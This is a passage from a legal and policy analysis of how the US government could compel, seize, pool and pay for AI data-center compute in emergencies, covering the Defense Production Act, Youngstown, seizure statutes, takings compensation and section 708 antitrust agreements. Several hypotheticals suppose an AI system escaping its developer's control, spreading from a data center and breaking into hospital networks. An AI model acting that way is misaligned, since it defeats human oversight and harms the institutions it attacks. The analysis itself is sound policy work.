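Anthropic did not give in to the threat, saying that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work too, but they did so before Hegseth's ultimatum. The public record therefore contains no clear case of an AI company giving in to a DPA threat. This is only weak evidence that such threats fail, because a company that gave in would have good reason not to disclose it.

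If a company yields in a private meeting, a court also has little to review. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats of legal action to make private companies suppress someone's speech, but that ruling would be harder to apply to a threat over contract terms or computing time. To claim in court that it had the power to compel, the government eventually has to put an order in writing.

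## Taking control of data centers and paying for their use

If a company refuses a written order, or carries it out too slowly to help in the emergency, officials may want to run its data center themselves. American law gives them much less authority to do this than to issue rated orders. Because the DPA no longer includes a requisition power, they would have to rely on laws that cover factories, communication lines, foreign property and electricity, and no court has decided whether any of these lets the government take over a data center.

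### The steel seizure of 1952

The DPA's original Title II let the president requisition and pay for equipment, materials and facilities if the need was immediate, no other source would do, and he had already tried to get them on fair terms. That power would have suited data centers reasonably well, but it lapsed on June 30, 1953 (Levin, 2025).

Title II was still in force in April 1952, when President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills without using it. The steelworkers' union had called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, during the Korean War. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents as operating managers for the government. The companies continued to collect revenue and could pay dividends. Truman reported the seizure to Congress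 the next morning, and Congress took no action.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. According to the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the two laws that allowed seizures. The government called the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. The Court held, six to three, that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. Being commander in chief did not entitle him to take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. Congress could have authorized the seizure, but in 1947 it had rejected a proposal to allow seizures in such disputes.

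The government also argued that the companies did not need an injunction because they could claim compensation later. The Court replied that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation for an unlawful taking, and that the harm to an operating business might be impossible to measure. An AI developer could make the second point more strongly, because a copied model or an abandoned training run is hard to price reliably.

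Even so, the government held the mills for 55 days, which would be most of a 90-day emergency. A trial judge ruled against the government on April 30, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day.

Some justices in the majority did not accept a flat rule. The encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer* notes that Justice Burton left open what a president could do if an invasion or attack were imminent. Justice Clark thought the Constitution gave the president extensive authority in a grave emergency. A president who seized a data center during an attack on the United States would probably rely on these two opinions.

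### Jackson's test and a seized data center

Judges today rely less on the majority opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* than on the concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been President Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson wrote that undefined presidential powers hold "both practical advantages and grave dangers for the country". His test sorts cases by what Congress had done, and Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* briefly summarizes it.

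The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action. Suppose that during a war a cloud provider refuses a military order, and officials take over its data center under a law that permits seizure after a refusal. The company could still argue that the law does not cover data centers, but it would have little chance of persuading a court that the president had acted without authorization from Congress.

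If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where much depends on the circumstances. This might apply if, in a peacetime emergency, an AI system is spreading from a data center, its operator refuses to shut it down, and federal agents take control of the building for two days. The government would argue that Congress never considered such a case. The operator would answer that Congress passed a law on closing communication facilities and limited it to war or the threat of war.

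Presidential power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress, as it probably would if the president seized a data center in peacetime to help the leading developer win a race with another country. Congress gave the president a requisition power, let it expire in 1953, and kept narrower seizure laws with conditions attached. This looks more like a decision to withhold the broader power than mere silence, although the government might argue that it was silence.

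### The laws that remain

| Law | When the government can use it | What it reaches | Main doubt about a data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | The armed forces or the nuclear weapons program need goods promptly, even in peacetime | The plant of a company that refuses or fails to fill an order | Computing time may be neither an "article" nor a "material" |
| Industrial mobilization law, 10 U.S.C. 4882 | War, or when war is imminent | A plant that can make arms or military supplies, after a refusal | A data center may not "manufacture" anything |
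| Communications Act, section 706 | War or the threat of war for wire facilities; any national emergency for radio | Communication facilities | Most of the work is calculation |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Property in which foreigners have an interest | It does not reach purely American property |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War or an electricity emergency | The generation and delivery of electricity | It gives no control over accelerators |

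The first two laws allow seizure only if a company does not comply with a government order. Section 18 applies to goods that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear program. Its text in the U.S. Code, *Utilization of industry*, allows the president to take immediate possession of a plant if the company "refuses or fails" to give his order precedence, deliver on time or supply the right quantity and quality. Managers who willfully fail to put the order first and fill it on time also risk up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

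The biggest practical obstacle in section 18 is that the president must notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of congressional session before placing an order worth more than $25 million. At $2 an hour each, that amount rents about 5,800 accelerators for 90 days, out of 1.72 million in the three-company pool. Recesses of more than three days do not count toward the 60 days, so the wait could last longer than the emergency. Either chamber may also veto the order. That veto is probably invalid, because the Supreme Court struck down a similar one in 1983, but the notice and waiting period might still apply.

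Section 18 has a special rule for steel that comes close to a compulsory pool. The president may require every American steel producer to set aside the same percentage of its output for military orders, and may seize the plants of any that refuse. Congress has never written a similar rule for compute. If it did, requiring equal percentages would settle the likely dispute over A giving up a larger share than C.

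The industrial mobilization law, section 4882 of Title 10 (section 2538 until January 2022), has no spending limit or waiting period. According to the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, it applies only when the country is at war or war is imminent, but it does not define "imminent" or expressly require Congress to declare war. The government may seize a plant if its owner refuses to prioritize the government's order, make what the government wants or sell at a price the responsible department considers reasonable. The plant must be able to make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or be easy to convert to making them.

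Government lawyers could argue that a data center makes things the armed forces need, such as repaired software and trained models. The company would reply that Congress put "services" and "facilities" in the DPA but left services out of this law, a strong argument that a court might well accept. Both laws apply much more clearly to a factory that assembles servers than to a data center that uses them.

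A company that fears seizure under the mobilization law can protect itself by obeying under protest, because that law allows seizure only after a refusal. Obeying offers less protection under Section 18, because a provider that tried to comply but delivered too few machines would still have failed to fill the order.

A government that seized a data center would need the operator's engineers and passwords to use it quickly. Tenants usually encrypt their data, and the software that assigns jobs to machines may run from another state. Without the operator's help, officials might have to erase the machines and set them up again, which could take weeks. Leaving the managers in place, as Truman did with the steel mills, would make even more sense for a data center, but neither seizure law requires the staff to stay.

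### Communication facilities and foreign property

Under the text in the U.S. Code, section 706 lets the president take control of radio facilities in an ordinary national emergency. To take control of wire facilities, which would include fiber-optic cables, he must proclaim that there is a war or a threat of war, and his control must end within six months after the war or threat does. People sometimes describe section 706 more broadly, as a power to take over the internet. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) also describes it more broadly, saying that it lets the president take control of wire or radio facilities in wartime or a national emergency.

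The Communications Act defines wire communication to include the facilities and services "incidental to" sending a message. A building that mainly routes internet traffic would probably qualify. Three months of model training is harder to describe as incidental to a transmission, even though the data entered and left by cable. Answering a user's question over the internet falls between these two cases.

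Section 706 would be more useful for cutting off a dangerous system than for gaining capacity. The president may close a wire facility, and might argue that he can block only certain connections instead. The Department of Justice once reasoned this way about radio, concluding that a president who could take over the country's stations could also control one just enough to stop harmful messages from leaving the country. But the president could not use the wire power if an AI system escaped its developer's control when there was no war or threat of war.

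The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president freeze or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. It could affect the capacity that the Emirati company G42 uses at Lake Mariner in New York State, or a data center that a Chinese company owned through an American subsidiary.

Freezing property keeps others from using it but does not transfer it to the government, so frozen accelerators would most likely stand idle. The president may confiscate property only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals, and only from foreigners who took part in the hostilities or attack or helped with them. It is very doubtful that officials could take over an American cloud company's buildings because a foreign investor owns a small stake in it, though they might claim that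 the investor's shares are a foreign interest.

### Emergency orders for backup generators

The Energy Department's power over electricity is the only one in the table that officials used on data centers in 2026. Section 202(c) lets the department order companies to generate and deliver electricity. Data centers keep diesel generators and batteries for power failures. On January 24, the department authorized the Texas grid operator to make data centers use this backup power, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). Two days later, it issued a similar order to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. The utility Duke Energy also received one, according to Wittenberg's *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (2026).

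The Department of Energy did this at least 12 more times between May and October, counting extensions, according to its *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). Under a July order, for example, PJM could make data centers and other large customers run their backup equipment just before or during a level 3 alert (*PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources*, 2026). At that level, a grid operator may start rolling blackouts, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power*. PJM had nearly used an earlier version of the order on the evening of July 2.

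These orders do not seize accelerators, which can keep running on the data center's own power while the grid serves other customers. But generators can run out of fuel, and a provider that does not trust its generators may pause a training run as a precaution. The July order exempts equipment that serves a critical need, including needs at defense sites and hospitals. A data center working on an official emergency project could probably claim the exemption, although a commercial site that does only some defense work might have to argue that it qualifies.

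Whether the government could also use the power to find electricity for a large pool depends partly on a September ruling. The department had ordered a Michigan coal plant, J.H. Campbell, to stay open past its planned closure in 2025. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that an emergency means a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity that calls for immediate action by the department rather than the states. The court vacated the order, according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, which counts 61 orders under section 202(c) in two years, compared with 21 from 1977 to 2024. On November 13 the department nevertheless issued the plant a new order that runs into February 2027.

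A sudden shortage during a cyberattack would probably still meet the court's test. Seeking more electricity over the next two years to win an AI race looks much more like the long-term planning that the court left to the states. In a war, the department does not have to determine that an emergency exists, because section 202(c) lists war as a separate trigger.

### What the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, even temporarily. Courts usually base the amount on what a willing buyer or tenant would have paid. Most of the leading cases on temporary takings come from the 1940s, when the government took over a great deal of property for the war.

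In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the government had taken part of a Chicago warehouse for about a year. General Motors held it on a long lease and had to clear out the car parts it stored there. The government wanted to pay the ordinary long-lease rent for an empty building. The Supreme Court held that it should pay the price of a short-term sublease, and that the cost of moving out was relevant to setting that price. The company could also claim for fixtures that the taking destroyed or made less valuable.

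Similarly, a customer who commits to a computer for five years usually pays less per hour than one who needs it for three months. If officials borrow the computer for 90 days, the provider can ask for the short-term price and argue that this price should reflect the cost of moving existing customers elsewhere.

In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court decided that the company could claim for any loss in the value of its customer routes, as well as rent for its building and machines. The Army had taken over Kimball's laundry in Omaha during World War II and run it for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving the public. Courts normally refuse to award compensation for lost goodwill, on the theory that an owner can reopen somewhere else, but Kimball could not do so while the Army was using its plant.

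An AI company could rely on *Kimball* if officials took all its compute and its customers left for a rival. The argument is weaker for Company B in the three-company pool because it would keep 60 percent of its machines and stay in business. A court might treat its lost customers as an ordinary business loss.

The third case began with a nationwide coal strike in 1943, when the government seized the mines and left the managers to run them. Government lawyers later claimed that the seizure was little more than a formality. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court held that it was a real taking and that the government had to pay for the losses it caused. The mine lost about $36,000 during the seizure, but the award was only $2,241, the part due to the government's decisions. If officials ran a data center and ordered costly changes, the owner could recover the cost of those changes,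 but not losses it would have suffered anyway.

Some companies that lose compute would get no compensation from the government. During World War I, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for a year, and a customer named Omnia lost a contract to buy steel at a good price. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing because it had taken the steel, not the contract. But in 1931 the Court ruled for International Paper, which had a right to draw water from a power company's canal at Niagara Falls. The government had requisitioned the power company's entire output, which cut off the water and stopped the paper mill.

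An AI developer that leases a particular building with its machines resembles International Paper. One with a contract for a certain number of computing hours, on whatever machines the provider chooses, is closer to Omnia. The first might therefore have a claim to compensation when the second does not, even if both lose the same amount of compute.

### The bill for the three-company pool

Renting the pool's 3.7 billion accelerator-hours would cost the government $7.4 billion at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The total would probably be higher at prices published in 2026.

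In January 2026 Amazon raised its price for short reservations of a machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips to $39.80 an hour, or just under $5 per chip. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. As a rough check, Anthropic leases computing power from SpaceXAI for up to $15 billion a year. Divided among the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents in Colossus 1, that would be $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, but the real rate is lower because the price also covers part of Colossus 2.

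| Company | Hours, in billions | At $2 an hour | At $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.16 | $4.3 billion | $10.8 billion |
| B | 1.04 | $2.1 billion | $5.2 billion |
| C | 0.52 | $1.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Total | 3.7 | $7.4 billion | $18.6 billion |

The higher total is more realistic for a short taking, but it is not a forecast of what a court would award. Amazon's price is for small blocks of accelerators, and nobody rents out 1.7 million at once. Newer chips tend to cost less for the same computation, so a pool with many of them would be cheaper. Amazon's price also includes electricity and staff, so the government would owe less if it took only the machines and paid for power and staff itself.

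An emergency would also raise the market price. The companies could not charge for all of that increase, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a requisitioned tugboat, that compensation excludes any value created by the government's own demand. It would be difficult to separate the increase caused by the government from the increase caused by frightened private customers, and each side would need economists to argue its case.

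Rent also omits losses that could be larger than the rent itself:

- A developer may have to abandon a half-finished training run or release a model three months late.
- Customers may leave and never come back.
- Researchers may resign if they have no machines to work with.
- Outsiders in the data center may learn trade secrets.

Courts would probably refuse to award compensation for most of these losses as separate items. A company could recover the value of some lost customers under *Kimball*, and it might have a separate claim if officials copied its model weights. Its shareholders would usually bear the rest, so even a patriotic company would have good reason to resist seizure and negotiate a contract.

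Under Section 706, the president decides what compensation is fair and sends the figure to Congress, which has to appropriate the money before any company is paid. A company that rejects the figure gets 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest. If the president set the three companies' compensation at $7.4 billion and they all objected, they would first receive about $5.6 billion.

### Requisition in Europe, Britain and China

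Under the EU Chips Act of 2023, the European Commission can require manufacturers to accept priority-rated orders for important sectors at a fair price if the member states' governments declare a crisis in the Council. This power applies only to companies that have received a special status under the act or accepted the duty in return for public support. The act covers chip production and gives the Commission no right to use accelerators already in data centers. Requisition remains mostly up to national governments. France's 2023 military planning law, for instance, allows the government to requisition goods and services when a threat endangers activities essential to the nation.

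The British government could act more directly. Emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 may allow it to requisition property "with or without compensation", and the wording does not exclude data centers. Ministers must believe that the need is urgent, that existing laws may not be enough and that the measure is proportionate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Ministers did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, for which Parliament passed a separate law.

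China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 has the broadest wording. After a decision to mobilize, the authorities may requisition equipment, facilities and other "civil resources" from organizations and individuals, who must comply. The state must return what it can and compensate owners for direct economic losses. A Chinese cloud company would be much less likely than an American one to persuade a court to stop the seizure.

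### When the data center is abroad

A government can normally send officials to take over a data center only on its own territory. If the US government wanted to use the machines on the Indonesian island of Batam, it would have to order their American owner, Oracle, to make them available. Oracle's engineers could perhaps assign the machines to US government work from the United States, but Indonesia could forbid the work or cut off the data center's electricity.

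American law is unclear about whether the government could take control of American companies' data centers abroad. Courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. Section 706 of the Communications Act covers wire facilities "within the jurisdiction of the United States", and nothing in the Defense Production Act expressly gives the government control of foreign data centers. A company could argue that Congress knows how to write such a rule, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 explicitly requires American technology companies to hand over data they store abroad. The government would answer that it was regulating decisions an American company makes at its headquarters.

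Contracts can also prevent the U.S. government from taking control of the machines an AI company uses. An order to Microsoft would cover at most its right to use Nscale's machines at Sines in Portugal. The Emirati government would have more control than the U.S. government over the site that G42 is building for OpenAI.

The host country might requisition the machines for its own use. British emergency regulations could apply to an American company's data center near London as they would to a British company's. If the same cyberattack hit the United States and Britain, both might claim the same accelerators, and the company could not obey both governments. An advance agreement between the two governments would be more useful than either country's seizure law.

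## Pooling by agreement, with protection from antitrust law

Officials who seize a data center still need its engineers, so a company's cooperation is usually more useful to them than seizure. Companies can agree to pool their compute, but most of those with enough of it are competitors, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, even in an emergency. Section 708 of the DPA gives them a defense under antitrust law if they join a voluntary agreement, which the government sponsors and supervises. Setting up such an agreement takes weeks at best, so it is most useful if the companies make it before they need it.

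### What competitors may not agree on

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. For a criminal violation, a company can be fined up to $100 million and a manager can be imprisoned for up to ten years. Customers who sue can recover three times their losses.

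Lending accelerators for 90 days to repair hospital software would probably pass that test. Planning the pool is the greater danger, because A, B and C would have to tell each other how much spare capacity they have, when their next data centers will open and perhaps what their customers pay. Each could later use those facts to set its own prices.

Suppose A gives up half its machines and asks B and C not to sign up the customers it has to drop. A prosecutor could call this understandable request an agreement to divide customers. A joint promise to release no new models until the emergency ends could look like an agreement to limit output.

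Encouragement from officials is not a defense to an antitrust charge. In the 1930s, oil companies bought surplus gasoline to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known of and approved the program. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), because Congress had set a procedure for obtaining immunity and the companies had not followed it.

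According to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, section 708 is the only part of the DPA that creates an antitrust defense. Even under a written, compulsory order, a company that shared compute with its rivals would therefore take a risk if it relied only on section 707, the general shield for companies that obey orders. It would be safer with both an order and an approved agreement.

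### Cooperation that is already lawful

Much emergency cooperation needs no protection from antitrust law. If three cloud providers each sign a contract with the Defense Department for 50,000 accelerators, they have agreed with the government but not with one another. Competitors may also rent machines to each other, as SpaceXAI does to Anthropic, as long as the lease does not disguise an anticompetitive agreement.

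The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research project before ruling it illegal. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days, anyone who sues successfully over the notified work recovers actual losses rather than three times that amount. The act does not protect partners who use a research project to agree on prices or customers.

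Companies can share security information too. In 2014 the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats in advanced AI.

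A company that is unsure whether a plan would break antitrust law can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. In April 2020 the department took only days to clear five medical distributors to work with FEMA on scarce supplies. A letter is much faster to get than a section 708 agreement, but it doesn't protect the company against private lawsuits, and the department can change its mind.

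Section 708 therefore matters most when competitors have to plan capacity together, divide jobs or customers among themselves, or reveal commercial secrets.

### The section 708 procedure

The procedure comes partly from the act and partly from FEMA's rules, *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950*, in the Code of Federal Regulations.

1. **Finding.** The president, or a Senate-confirmed official to whom he has delegated the power, finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The 2012 order delegates the power to department heads who hold other powers under the act, so the commerce secretary could sponsor an agreement on compute.
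2. **Permission to approach the companies.** The sponsor sends the attorney general and FEMA a proposal with the purpose, the supporting facts and the likely participants. A delegated sponsor must consult the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days before consulting industry, and needs the attorney general's approval to go ahead.
3. **Meetings.** The sponsor announces each drafting meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead and chairs it. The Justice Department and the FTC attend, and someone makes a verbatim transcript. Any interested person may come unless the sponsor closes the meeting to protect classified information, trade secrets or other protected material.
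4. **Certification.** The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. FEMA's administrator must approve the certification.
5. **Antitrust finding.** After consulting the FTC, the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the purpose, and that it could not reasonably be achieved without one. The agreement can then take effect.
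6. **Plan of action.** The participants write down how they will carry out the agreement. A plan of action needs the same certification and finding as the agreement itself.

An agreement on compute might commit companies in general terms to help defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The plan of action would specify how many accelerators each company provides, who schedules the jobs and how the companies protect one another's model weights.

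Supervision continues once the work begins. The sponsor must call or approve every meeting to carry out the agreement, and a federal employee must attend. Participants must keep their records for five years, including messages among themselves about the work. The meeting rules suit quarterly meetings of shipping executives better than engineers connecting networks at all hours, so a compute agreement would probably need federal staff in the operations room around the clock.

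Participants must also be "reasonably representative" of their industry or the relevant part of it. Officials who invited only A, B and C would need to explain why they left out smaller cloud providers.

The first meeting can't take place for at least ten days, and 17 is more realistic if the sponsor waits for approval before announcing the meeting. The act allows a faster process if the president personally determines that a particular agreement is necessary because of an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". The sponsor can then skip the ten-day consultation, and the government can publish its notices as soon as practicable. The attorney general apparently still has to approve the approach to the companies and make the antitrust finding.

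The shortcut would apply to a cyberattack that had shut down part of the power grid, but not to an AI race in which no infrastructure had been damaged. It might also be unavailable if an AI system had escaped its developer's control but had not yet damaged anything.

### How far the protection goes

The FTC calls section 708 a limited antitrust exemption. A company that joins an agreement can still face a lawsuit or prosecution. For its defense, it must prove that it complied with the section and the rules, that it acted within the approved agreement or plan, and that the government authorized and actively supervised the arrangement. The defense fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

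If engineers from A and B share chip-failure data that the plan calls for, the defense should cover them, but it would not cover a lunch conversation the same day about prices for business customers. Talks to develop an agreement receive protection before anyone approves it, but only if the government initiated the agreement and the participants follow the rules.

The defense also covers similar state laws. It does not bind the European Commission, which could investigate the effects of an American pool on European customers. It also does not protect companies against claims over privacy or stolen trade secrets.

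Section 708 also gives a company a defense if it breaks a contract because it is carrying out an agreement during an emergency. The company must show that carrying out the agreement was the predominant cause of the breach, and it must still limit the other party's losses. A cloud provider that cut off a customer despite having idle machines elsewhere would have a weak case.

Section 708 is permanent, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so companies could make or keep a voluntary agreement even if the rest of the act lapsed in December. But the section that defines "national defense" broadly would lapse. An opponent could then argue that an agreement to protect hospitals or banks no longer had a clear basis. Also naming a military purpose in the agreement would reduce that risk.

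### Ships, aircraft and medical supplies

The government has long-standing arrangements for using private ships and aircraft in a war. Section 708 supports the arrangement for ships, while the one for aircraft relies mainly on contracts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, FEMA also used section 708 to create an arrangement for medical supplies.

| | Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement | Civil Reserve Air Fleet | FEMA's pandemic agreement |
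|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1997 | Early 1950s | August 2020 |
| Legal form | Section 708 agreement, with contracts | Contracts between the government and each airline | Section 708 agreement |
| Commitment | For preference in defense cargo, at least half of a carrier's militarily useful US-flag capacity in the last stage | A minimum share of an airline's suitable long-range aircraft, with crews | No fixed amount |
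| Activation | Three stages | Three stages, with aircraft ready 24 to 48 hours after assignment | Plans of action for particular supplies |
| Use | Apparently never activated | 1990–91, 2003 and 2021 | Planning and information sharing |

Shipping companies join the sealift agreement mainly because members get preference for the Defense Department's peacetime cargo. They settle the method of payment before an emergency. The Maritime Administration and the military's transport command sponsor the agreement, and company planners meet officials to work out which ships would carry which cargo.

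The sealift agreement also addresses the problem A faced with its dropped customers. A carrier that gives its ships to the military may lose its commercial customers for good. The agreement lets carriers arrange to carry each other's cargo during an activation so that the company that gave up ships keeps its place in the market. Without section 708, this would look much like dividing customers. Cloud providers could use a similar arrangement, in which B would serve A's displaced customers for 90 days and then return them to A.

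Airlines similarly commit aircraft in return for a share of peacetime military business. In August 2021, the Pentagon activated 18 of the roughly 450 aircraft then enrolled, drawing on six airlines, to help move people evacuated from Afghanistan. The aircraft flew from safe transit points, not from Kabul. The 1990–91 activation for the Gulf War was much larger, and civilian aircraft carried well over half of the troops who traveled by air. In both cases the airlines kept using their own crews and mechanics while the military assigned the missions, a division of labor that would also suit data centers.

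FEMA had no such agreement ready in 2020. President Trump delegated the section 708 power for the pandemic on March 27. FEMA held its public drafting meeting in May, the agreement took effect on August 17, and the first plan of action, for protective equipment, followed in December. FEMA later added plans for supplies such as tests, drugs and medical gases. The companies waited nearly five months for a framework and more than eight for the first plan. By comparison, the government had a ventilator contract with General Motors in 12 days.

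These precedents support making an agreement in advance. However, lending accelerators puts commercial secrets at greater risk than lending ships or aircraft, because a visiting team on a developer's network might learn a great deal.

### The COVID-19 computing consortium

The closest precedent for pooling compute is the Covid-19 computing consortium, which began with a conversation at IBM on March 11 and 12, 2020. IBM, the White House science office, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation set it up within a week. *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) was written by people who helped to run the consortium, but it is fairly open about what went wrong.

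IBM took the idea to the national laboratories over the following weekend and to the White House on March 17. Trump announced the consortium on March 22. The first researcher applied on March 24 and the first project started on March 26. By May 9 the consortium had received 100 proposals.

It moved this fast because the organizers adapted a system the National Science Foundation already used to assign supercomputer time. That system handled almost 2,000 requests a year, and adapting it took a few days. The organizers also did without formal legal agreements among the members. Each member accepted a short statement of intent to provide machines and experts free of charge, at its own risk and without liability to the others, and not to try to influence or restrict any other member.

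The consortium's founders included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, NASA, two universities and several national laboratories. In June 2020 the Department of Energy put the commercial cost of the pooled resources at more than $1 billion and noted that many of the technology companies were "normally competitors". The consortium grew from about 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) to over 600, with 43 members and more than 50,000 GPUs.

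That is small by today's standards. Supercomputer ratings normally use 64-bit numbers, and an H100 can do at most about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so about 9,000 H100s would match the whole consortium. The three-company pool of 1.72 million would be about 190 times larger.

Outside scientists applied for time by describing their projects. A committee of experts judged each project's likely benefit, its technical approach, the team's experience and whether it needed a supercomputer. A second committee, with members from the organizations that owned the machines, matched each approved project to a computer. The researchers then signed the host's usual access agreement. This step typically took a day or two, although the organizers had expected it to cause delays.

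The consortium supported more than 115 projects, which had produced over 70 publications, datasets and other results by the end of 2021. They included studies of the virus's structure, searches for drugs and models of medical supply chains. Brase and colleagues call the consortium's effect on the pandemic "mixed". Work with patients was closest to practical use, but it did less well than basic science. The teams doing this work tended to have less experience with supercomputers, patient data was hard to obtain, and the consortium had weak links to hospitals and emergency agencies.

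The lack of formal agreements also caused problems. Without terms for protecting secrets, the consortium could accept only work that researchers would publish, which probably discouraged drug companies. It had no common accounting system either, so its managers lacked good data on how much of the pooled capacity researchers used.

Its success is weaker evidence about frontier AI than one might expect from the list of members. Each company lent its machines to outsiders for separate scientific projects. Amazon and Google did not have to connect their networks, reveal their plans or build a product together, and the statement of intent ruled out restricting one another. The antitrust risk was therefore low, and the members operated without a section 708 agreement. Companies could organize software repairs during a cyberattack in the same way, but not a joint training run by three AI developers.

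### The plan for a standing reserve

In October 2021 the White House proposed making the arrangement permanent. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) modeled the plan on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet and the merchant marine. Government, university and company computing centers would sign agreements in advance and do their normal work between emergencies. A program office would set the conditions for activation, run at least one exercise a year and match projects to machines. A separate federal body would approve the rules for activation and for allocating machines.

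Under the plan, the office would cost $2 million a year and the software platform linking the members another $2 million. The machines would cost far more, because the council estimated, from agencies' experience with similar arrangements, that the reserve would need 20 percent more capacity than normal work required. An agency that spends $500 million a year on computing would need another $100 million. In return for money to expand, a center would give the reserve a much larger share of its machines during an emergency.

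The council had good reason to want spare capacity, because the consortium had taken machines and staff away from other research and delayed projects unrelated to the pandemic. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, one of only seven respondents to the government's request for comments, wanted a stricter commitment, under which members could not refuse if their machines matched an identified need. It also warned that the emergency might put some machines out of action. None of the three largest cloud companies sent comments of its own.

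Almost three years later, the reserve was "not yet an operational entity", according to *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024). At the exercise, held in Washington in August 2024, 20 experts, mostly from government agencies, discussed a hypothetical gas spill in Chesapeake Bay and a hypothetical eruption of Mount Rainier. They had not settled which emergencies should trigger the reserve, or whether it should only support research or also help with urgent tasks such as planning evacuations.

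They thought that agencies could solve the technical problems fairly quickly with enough effort. Legal authority was the greater obstacle, because getting permission to share machines or data could take months even in a crisis and might require a new law. The organizers had left private companies for a later exercise, so this one did not test whether Amazon or Google would accept the terms.

The reserve has a pilot office, with members from the Defense and Energy departments, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, lists a workshop in March 2025 as its latest activity. The United States has had a reasonable plan for a computing reserve since 2021 but apparently has no compute committed to it.

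### The coordination proposals of 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but competitors that agree to slow down are jointly limiting their output, which could expose them to antitrust claims.

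On September 29, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it provides no antitrust protection. A few days later Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", which does not change antitrust law either. Trump could delegate the section 708 power to Clayton if Clayton held a Senate-confirmed post, but the attorney general would still have to approve any agreement.

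Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had already proposed a change in the law. Their amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, submitted on July 13 and printed in full in the Congressional Record (2026), would allow two kinds of cooperation.

Companies could exchange information or "assistance" to protect against serious AI security risks. These risks include AI that helps people build biological or cyber weapons, AI that escapes human control, and theft by countries such as China. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first told the attorney general in writing which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction would go.

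The definition of assistance includes hardware, so the amendment could cover some pooling. If an AI system had broken into hospital networks, Company A could lend Company B accelerators to find and repair the networks' weaknesses. But the help must be for the "exclusive purpose" of security, and no more than an insubstantial part of it may serve any other purpose. A company that sold the model from a joint training run would struggle to meet this test, even if it argued that the run would reduce the danger from a Chinese AI system.

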